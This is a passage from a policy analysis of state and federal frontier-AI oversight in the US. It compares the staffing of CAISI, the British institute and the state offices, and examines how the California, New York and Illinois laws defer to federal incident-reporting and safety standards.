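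These estimates assume that each technical employee would earn $195,200, the top of the normal federal scale in Washington in 2025, and cost about $350,000 with overhead. The institute does not give CAISI's current headcount, but at that rate $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing. It says senior researchers would have to earn more than the normal maximum, which some special federal hiring rules allow.

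Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger than CAISI. It has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models, according to DSIT, its parent government department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. In October 2026, the British government promised the institute another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

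California has assigned only a few people to SB 53. The California Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) lists two positions at the Office of Emergency Services and eight at the state Justice Department. According to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee (2026), the Department of Technology asked for one manager and some money for temporary staff or consultants, and legislative staff recommended approving the request. The manager will mainly coordinate with other agencies, but the department must also assess the risks of frontier models and recommend changes to the law's definitions.

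The emergency office has 1,914 positions. It received slightly more money to help cities and counties plan for household pets during evacuations than for SB 53. Legislators passed SB 53 without an estimate of what it would cost the office, because amendments came after the fiscal analysis, according to the same committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026).

In August 2026, New York's Department of Financial Services advertised two senior management posts, with applications due by September 17, less than four months before the law takes effect. One notice, *Assistant Director for Policy, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education* (2026), lists ten years of relevant work, including three involving AI, as a qualification. The successful applicant will manage "AI experts and policy staff", but the notice does not give the number of staff or the office's budget. Illinois's staffing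 plans are also unclear.

| Body | Staff for frontier AI | Yearly budget | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | No headcount in the budget estimates | About $15 million in 2026, including the loan | Up to about $195,200 on the normal scale |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | About $80 million, before the increase of October 2026 | Most offers between £65,000 and £145,000 (about $87,000 to $195,000) |
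| New York's RAISE office | No total in the job notices | No total in the job notices | $127,507 to $160,911 for an assistant director |
| California Office of Emergency Services | 2 positions | $618,000 | No figure in the budget report |
| California Justice Department | 8 positions | $2.2 million | No figure in the budget report |
| California Department of Technology | 1 position requested | $360,000 once for temporary help, plus the manager's salary | No figure in the budget request |

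### Whether states are taking CAISI's experts

The states have probably taken very few experts from CAISI so far. California's budget papers list eleven positions for SB 53, most of them at the state Justice Department, which needs lawyers and investigators more than people who can test models. The listed spending is about $3.2 million, less than a twentieth of the $69 million gap between CAISI's budget and what the Institute for Progress says CAISI needs.

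The most New York offers an assistant director is about $34,000 below the top of the normal federal pay scale. The jobs are not identical, but an expert at CAISI would have little financial reason to take the New York job.

Congress has limited CAISI more than the states have. In June 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorize only $20 million a year for the center and cap the number of "critical technical experts" it could hire, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, said the money was not enough. He proposed raising the amount to $100 million and removing the cap, but withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers.

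President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also told Obernolte at a hearing in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026).

The supply of experts can also grow. Britain founded its institute in 2023 and hired its technical staff mostly at salaries no higher than the top of the normal federal scale. Good pay matters, but interesting work and a large team of capable colleagues seem to attract people too. However, Britain may have taken some of its staff from other governments, and its experience does not prove that every American state could build a similar team. Training new evaluators takes time, and the labs and audit firms are hiring too.

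States can recruit some people whom CAISI cannot. A researcher with a family in San Francisco or New York may not want to move to Washington, and another may not want to work for the current administration. Most federal civil service jobs are open only to citizens, while states can hire many permanent residents. According to New York's notice, the department will not sponsor work visas, so it still cannot hire many of the foreign researchers in American AI. Some of the staff CAISI has lost may prefer a state job to one in industry, but there is no public count of how many have gone to work for a state.

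The talent argument would be much stronger if California adopted the recommendations that Newsom received in November 2026. The state would then need experts much like those at CAISI to write its safety standards and judge the results of independent tests. If New York and Illinois followed, the three states would compete with CAISI and with one another for the same specialists.

### A second regulator as insurance

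Concentrating expertise in one agency is risky because political leaders can weaken that agency. The Atomic Energy Commission is an early example. It both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics thought it was too close to the industry. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. The Commerce Department hired the first in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST, the center's parent agency, took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By November the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and still had no permanent director.

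The center had also stopped publishing its evaluations of frontier models. In June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to have it start again, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). ABC News reported in November that the center's research was still not public. The center has still published some work, as NIST lists newer draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks.

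In October, the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told ABC News that this could let politics affect the center's findings, or lead officials to soften them to please the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

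State offices do not report to the president, so they could keep working if CAISI were weakened, but they could not replace it. No state has CAISI's testing agreements with developers, or its access to classified information and to federal specialists in nuclear and biological weapons. California's two emergency-office employees could not test a new model even if its developer gave them full access.

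States can still preserve information. A developer must send its incident reports to California whatever happens at CAISI, and a change of president cannot stop the state from publishing its yearly summary. But SB 53 defines an incident narrowly, which limits how much this protects the public. More staff would not solve that problem, since the state office cannot study an incident that nobody has to report.

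### Teams that are too small

A regulator may need a minimum number of specialists to be useful at all. Suppose a developer's risk report covers biological weapons, hacking, protection against theft and loss of control, and each subject needs a different expert. Three states with two experts each would employ six people, but no state could judge the whole report. A joint team of four, with one expert per subject, could do so and leave two people free for other work.

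An official who doesn't understand part of a report may have to trust the developer's summary of it. The state would then appear to be overseeing the company while providing little scrutiny. This could be worse than having no office if residents or members of Congress assumed that someone had checked the model. A small office can still handle simpler tasks, such as checking that a framework covers every required topic and that reports arrive on time.

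Testing gains even more from a large team, because most of the work comes at the start. The Institute for Progress says engineers may spend months building a set of tests, but can then use it on many models for years before it needs a major update. A state that built its own tests would repeat that initial work. It could avoid some of it by using Inspect, Britain's open-source testing software, but its staff would still have to know which tests to run and how to interpret the results.

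### Ways to share experts

State and federal officials could share reports so that fewer people have to analyze them. California's law already allows its officials to send incident reports to the federal government. New York's *Assistant Director for Operations, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education* (2026) lists among the job's duties managing daily relations with other governments. If CAISI's specialists read the most technical reports, the states would not each need a biologist.

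Sharing does not happen automatically, even within the federal government. Weeks after Anthropic released Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, the federal agency that helps protect critical infrastructure still had no access to it, according to the Institute for Progress. A written agreement could set who receives a report, how quickly, and who must reply. It would also have to protect trade secrets and details that could help an attacker.

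Joint testing would give states some influence over CAISI's work without requiring them to build their own laboratories. The British and American centers have already run a joint exercise. CAISI could let state specialists suggest questions, watch a test and read the full results. Developers would have to agree, because their cooperation with CAISI is voluntary. Classified tests would still be closed to most state employees.

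Governments can also lend each other staff. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows temporary assignments between federal agencies and state governments, usually for up to two years. A CAISI evaluator could spend six months helping New York write its reporting rules, or a state official could learn to run tests at CAISI. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions arrangements for guest researchers. The Institute for Progress calls staff loans a piecemeal solution that would not be enough even for a limited CAISI, but a borrowed expert can train several colleagues before returning.

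States could rely on one another's reviews without federal help, as state insurance regulators already do. An insurer's home state examines its finances, and other states generally accept the results if the home state meets common standards. New York's Department of Financial Services regulates insurers, so it knows this system well.

The same approach could work for frontier AI because the three states require almost the same safety framework. New York could review each framework and send its findings to California and Illinois, whose attorneys general would still decide for themselves whether to sue. New York can charge developers, so it could pay for a larger team than any of the three states needs alone. The arrangement would become less useful if California adopted stricter standards, because New York's reviewers would no longer check everything California required.

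## How a state law can defer to federal rules

States can also avoid repeating federal work by accepting a federal rule in place of their own. All three frontier AI laws contain a deference clause, which lets a developer satisfy some or all of the state's requirements by following an approved federal standard. Unlike preemption, which Congress controls, a deference clause lets the state decide when to accept a federal standard.

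Such clauses are older than AI regulation. Under California's data-breach law, for instance, a hospital can meet the state's requirements for the content of a notice to patients by following the corresponding federal health privacy rules. The legislature could name the exact federal provision because it already existed. No federal rule on reporting AI incidents existed in 2025, so SB 53 sets conditions that a future rule would have to meet.

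### How California's clause works

The clause is in subdivisions (h) to (j) of section 22757.13, SB 53's section on incident reporting, as reprinted by GovBuddy. It allows California's Office of Emergency Services to issue a regulation approving a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal document's standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require developers to report to California.

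A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to the office. It then counts as complying with California's reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it breaks the federal standard, it violates California law. This continues until the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes its approval. The office must revoke that approval if the federal text no longer meets the conditions.

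Voluntary federal guidance can become binding under state law once California approves it. Suppose CAISI published guidance in which it asked developers to report incidents within ten days. CAISI could not punish a company that ignored it. But if California approved the guidance and a developer declared that it would comply, a report on day 12 would break state law, even though California's ordinary deadline is 15 days. The Attorney General could probably seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a large developer, although the penalty clause lists particular failures and does not mention federal standards.

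A developer would gain little by making that choice. California's own report needs only the date, the reasons the event counts as an incident, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. To avoid filing it, the developer would turn voluntary guidance into a legal duty with a shorter deadline. The clause would be more useful if the federal rule were mandatory, because the developer would have to meet the federal deadline anyway.

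The clause also doesn't require developers to give notice before withdrawing. A developer that has chosen the ten-day guidance could discover an incident, withdraw on day nine and claim California's full 15 days. Requiring 30 days' notice would prevent this.

### The clauses in New York and Illinois

New York's clause is nearly identical to California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* calls it a "federal reciprocity provision", although the federal government accepts nothing from New York in return. The main difference is that a developer using the federal standard must send New York a copy of each incident report when it sends the report to federal authorities, according to the text published by the New York State Senate.

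Unlike New York, California does not require developers to send the state a copy of the incident reports they file with the federal government. A developer could report a loss of control to the federal government but not to California, and the incident might never appear in California's annual summary. Ziosi expects many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. New York's requirement meets that need with one more email. If a report contained classified information that federal law barred the developer from sharing, federal law would override the duty to send a copy.

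Illinois also has a deference clause, headed "Interoperability". The state's emergency management agency must approve any federal text that qualifies, whereas the offices in California and New York may decline. But a federal text has to do more to qualify in Illinois. It must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois law and require independent audits at least as demanding as the state's own. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither of the other states makes audits a condition.

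| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a federal rule can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole act, read literally |
| Whether the state must approve a rule that qualifies | No | No | Yes |
| How it approves one | Regulation | Regulation | Notice on the agency's website |
| Whether the federal rule must require audits | No | No | Yes |
| Whether the developer must copy its federal reports to the state | No | Yes | No |

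An approved federal rule could also replace much more in Illinois. Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, a developer that follows one counts as complying with "this Act". Read literally, that includes the state's whistleblower protections and yearly fee, though a federal rule could qualify without covering either. Morrison Foerster reads the clause more narrowly, as replacing only the corresponding state requirements. That reading is more sensible, and the words "to the extent that" give it some support, but a developer that wanted to stop paying the fee could cite the broader wording.

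Illinois's clause can also give developers less relief than the others. If Congress passed a strict reporting rule without audits, California and New York could accept it, but Illinois could not, even for incident reports.

### A seven-day rule and a 48-hour rule

The three states' deadlines limit how much a deference clause can simplify. A federal rule might define incidents as the states do and require a report within seven days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California could approve that rule because seven days is stricter than its own 15-day deadline. New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours, less than half as long as the federal rule would, so their officials could hardly call it substantially equivalent.

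Suppose a developer discovers an incident at 9 a.m. on a Monday. It must report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday and to the federal agency by the following Monday. California's approval saves it one short form, but it must still meet the 72-hour deadline.

If the federal deadline were 48 hours, with the same 24-hour rule for emergencies, it would be stricter than all three states' deadlines. The developer could report to the federal agency by Wednesday morning and send New York a copy, and would not have to file anything further with California. Illinois would still require its own report unless the federal rule also required audits.

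A shorter deadline does not always make a rule stricter, though. A federal rule that allowed 48 hours for every incident would be slower than the states' rules in the most urgent cases. All three laws require a developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering that an incident puts lives at imminent risk. In California, the federal standard would replace the section that contains this duty. The office should therefore refuse a flat 48-hour rule, or state in its regulation that the 24-hour duty still applies.

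A reporting deadline also depends on when the clock starts. New York's 72 hours can begin as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A federal 48-hour clock might begin only when the developer confirms the incident. If a developer had strong evidence on Monday morning but did not confirm the incident until Friday morning, its New York report would be due on Thursday and its federal report three days later, on Sunday.

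### Who decides what is equivalent

None of the three laws defines "substantially equivalent", and deadlines are only part of the comparison. A federal rule could require a report within a day but only for incidents that killed at least ten people, while the state laws cover a loss of control that injures one person. The federal reports would arrive sooner, but there would be far fewer.

Federal housing law uses the same phrase. The Department of Housing and Urban Development refers discrimination complaints to state agencies if state law offers "substantially equivalent" protection. It first compares the state's law with the federal one, then examines how well the state agency does its work. SB 53 requires only the first kind of comparison, so California could approve a federal reporting rule that nobody enforced.

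New York can more easily settle the meaning in advance because its new office can write rules to implement the act. California's law grants no similar general power, according to Cooley. The state's emergency office can approve particular federal texts by regulation, so developers may have to infer its standard from the texts it approves.

New York's power to write rules could also reduce the benefit of deference. The office may require more reporting, such as information about what a developer did after an incident. An approved federal rule would replace only the incident report, so the developer would still have to give New York any other information the office required.

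Developers have little recourse if a state doesn't decide whether to approve a federal rule. California and New York may refuse to approve even a stricter federal rule, and neither law sets a deadline or lets a developer demand a decision. A state that distrusted the federal administration could keep requiring duplicate reporting for years. The Illinois agency must approve a rule that qualifies, but it has no deadline either.

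### Federal measures that might qualify

No state appears to have approved a federal standard by early December 2026. California's official page on incident reporting, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, explains how to submit reports but lists no federal alternative. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. The law firm Davis Polk called the New York office that will make these decisions "as-yet-unnamed".

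The states have had no suitable federal law, regulation or guidance to approve. CAISI's agreements with developers cover model testing and are none of these. The terms of the June executive order's framework are not public, so state officials could not compare them with their own rules. NIST's recent draft guidance on dangerous abilities fits the required purpose, but it covers measuring what models can do, not reporting incidents.

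The most promising federal rules for states to defer to are the minimum standards for internal controls due by January 31, 2027, under the White House accord. If the standards include a deadline for reporting serious incidents, California could treat them as guidance, even though the accord is voluntary. Illinois would find this harder because its clause requires the federal text to mandate audits, and a company could argue that a voluntary accord does not mandate anything.

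The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would be strict enough to satisfy all three states, but they would preempt the states' own rules, so no state would need to approve the federal ones. A deference clause is useful only when a federal rule leaves state law in force, as voluntary guidance or a federal floor would.

If Congress passed the draft Great American AI Act and let its three-year preemption of state laws expire, California could then accept the federal 15-day deadline and spare developers a second report, but New York could not easily do the same.

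Deference clauses could also make a federal floor more acceptable to companies, because they could follow the federal rules alone in any state that accepted them. But companies will value a deference clause much less than preemption, because a state can revoke its approval or tighten its law so that the federal rules no longer qualify.

### Other places where SB 53 gives way

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* to the State Senate, Newsom (2025) acknowledged that the deference clause covers only part of the law. He called the clause a "compliance pathway" for incident reports. He wrote that if national standards matched or exceeded SB 53, the state would have to act again so that businesses did not face duplicate or conflicting requirements. He encouraged the legislature to align the rest of the law with federal standards once they existed, while "maintaining the high bar established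 by SB 53".

Newsom was offering to defer only to a strong national law. The message binds neither the legislature nor the next governor, and California's requirements may soon become stricter. Recommendations that the governor released in November 2026 would widen incident reporting. If the legislature adopted them, a federal rule that copied SB 53's current definition of an incident might no longer be substantially equivalent, in which case the emergency office would have to revoke any approval it had given.

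The recommended safety standards and testing requirements would also need deference clauses, since the existing clause covers only reporting. According to Newsweek, lawmakers introduced a series of AI bills on the first day of the new legislative session, including some on independent oversight of frontier developers. Lawmakers could add the clauses to those bills.

SB 53 also encourages California to use federal definitions. The Department of Technology must align its yearly recommendations with definitions in federal law or regulation, as far as these are consistent with the act's purposes. For example, the department would have good reason to recommend the FRONTIER Act's lower revenue threshold if Congress adopted it. But it could reject a federal definition that covered only companies with more than $50 billion in revenue, because that would exempt developers SB 53 is meant to cover.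 This duty applies to the definitions of a frontier model and the two kinds of developer, but not to that of a critical safety incident, which has caused the most trouble.

SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. For example, if a Defense Department contract forbade a company to disclose a failure on a classified system, California could not punish the company for keeping silent. The risk is that a federal agency can put a broad secrecy term in a contract without asking Congress. The word "strictly" should limit the exception to cases where the company cannot obey both the contract and SB 53. New York's law has no such exception.

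SB 53 also says that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, which changes little because the Constitution already ensures this. The act provides that if one part is held invalid, the rest stays in force. Together, these provisions make it clear that if Congress preempted only the incident reporting rules, developers would still have to publish their safety frameworks.

Federal standards can also become enforceable under state law through those frameworks. A large developer has to describe how it incorporates national standards, and it must comply with what it publishes. If CAISI issued guidance on testing for biological risks and a company promised in its framework to follow it, California could penalize the company for failing to do so. No state office has to approve the guidance first. The company could drop the promise later, but it would have to publish the change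 and its reasons within 30 days.

### Automatic expiry

A state law can also expire automatically when a federal law takes effect. Companies would not have to wait for a state office to compare the two laws, and Congress would not have to argue about preemption.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, is a different bill from the one that became law in Illinois. As Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February, it would no longer apply once a federal law or regulation established "overlapping requirements for developers of frontier models". The bill does not specify how much overlap is enough or who decides. The question might reach a court only after a disaster, when a developer and the people suing it disagreed about whether the act was still in force.

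SB 3444 would shield developers from liability for catastrophic harm that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published and followed a safety protocol. Developers would lose this shield if the law expired because a new federal rule overlapped with it, so they would have reason to argue that the rule did not overlap. With a law like SB 53, which mainly imposes duties, they would argue the opposite.

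Expiry is most dangerous when the federal law is weak. If SB 53 had a clause like this one, a federal law requiring developers to publish a one-page summary of their safety practices might end the whole California law. An industry that could not win preemption openly could ask Congress for a minor rule that triggered the clause. A state could guard against this by letting its law expire only if a state official certifies that the federal law is at least as protective. Expiry would then be less automatic, but Congress could not end the state law by accident.

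### Adopting federal standards by reference

A state can adopt the federal standard as its rule instead of withdrawing its own. For example, it could require every large developer to follow CAISI's guidance on protecting model weights. The state would need few experts because federal staff would have written the standard. The state could also enforce the standard even if the federal government treated it as voluntary.

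The legislature then has to decide what happens when the federal standard changes. In income tax law, for example, California follows the federal tax code as it stood on a fixed date, while New York and Illinois generally follow the current version. A fixed date keeps control with state lawmakers but can become outdated. California left its date at January 1, 2015, for about ten years.

A state law that automatically follows future federal changes avoids this problem but raises a constitutional one. Courts in many states have held that a legislature may not hand its lawmaking power to Congress or a federal agency in this way. New York's constitution restricts laws that incorporate other laws by reference, and it needed an express exception before the state's income tax could follow federal definitions as they changed. A New York law that adopted all of CAISI's future standards would be open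 to a constitutional challenge.

SB 53's deference clause reduces this risk because California's emergency office has to approve each federal text, but the federal government can still amend a text after the office approves it. If a federal agency lengthened its deadline from seven days to 30, a developer could take the full 30 days and still comply with California law until the office revoked its approval. The office has no deadline for noticing the change and few staff to look for it. The legislature could fix this by having each approval cover only the version the office reviewed.

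### Relying on a federal evaluation

SB 3444 would also let a developer meet the bill's conditions by cooperating with a federal testing body. A developer that had written a similar safety protocol could sign an agreement giving a federal agency access to its frontier models for research and evaluation. The agreement would have to help evaluate risks, such as those from hacking and biology, and let the government release information about models already on the market. The developer would then file a certificate with the state's Attorney General.

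This is attractive for a state that cannot test models itself, but the bill requires only that an agreement exist. A model could do alarmingly well on a test of biological weapons skills, and its developer would still qualify for the liability shield. The agreement must allow the government to publish its findings, but the government does not have to publish them, and CAISI has stopped doing so.

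State law could also require the developer to send the state the results in confidence and explain how it will deal with any serious problem. State officials would then need enough expertise to understand the results, but much less than they would need to run the tests.

SB 3444 would give developers alternatives to relying on the federal government. A developer could agree to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements for general-purpose AI, or comply with another state's substantially similar law. These options would remain if CAISI closed. A legislature that worries about the stability of federal institutions could include similar alternatives without copying the liability shield.

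### One duty at a time

A state can also drop each duty from its law separately, as the federal government takes that duty over. A federal reporting rule would replace the state's reporting rule, and a federal audit requirement the state's audits. The state's whistleblower protections would stay until Congress passed its own. Bullock wants Congress to take a similar approach, called one-to-one preemption. California and New York already defer this way for a single duty.

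A weak or incomplete federal law does the least damage under this approach. If Congress required good incident reports but poor audits, Illinois could accept the reports and keep its own audits, whereas its present clause would force it to reject both. The approach also creates more work, because state officials have to compare each duty separately and companies have to track which government's rule applies to each one. A company might have one federal deadline for reporting incidents but still file its quarterly risk summaries with three states.

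### If the federal body disappears

Deferring to a federal standard is safe only while a federal agency keeps administering it. Suppose California had approved a CAISI guidance document on incident reporting, and Congress then stopped funding the center. The document might remain online with its standards unchanged, and developers could comply with California law by sending reports to an address that nobody monitored. The emergency office would not have to revoke its approval, because the conditions for approval concern the document's contents, not whether anyone reads the reports.

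The damage would be smaller in New York, whose office would still receive its copies. It would be greatest in a state whose law had expired, because the legislature would have to pass the law again, and companies used to operating without it would have good reason to object. Under a deference clause, by contrast, the state's own duty remains law and applies again as soon as the office revokes its approval.

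State enforcement gives some further protection. In all three states, breaking an approved federal standard violates state law, so a state attorney general could sue even if federal officials ignored the violation, unless Congress had displaced all state law in the field.

The legislatures could make their clauses more reliable with a few amendments. California and Illinois could require copies of federal reports, as New York does. All three could make approval depend on a working federal agency that receives and reviews the reports, and let each approval lapse after two years unless the state renews it. Developers would then be somewhat unsure every two years which deadline applied, but the burden would be small, because a developer that had to return to the state's rule would only have to send its report to another office, at most a few days sooner.
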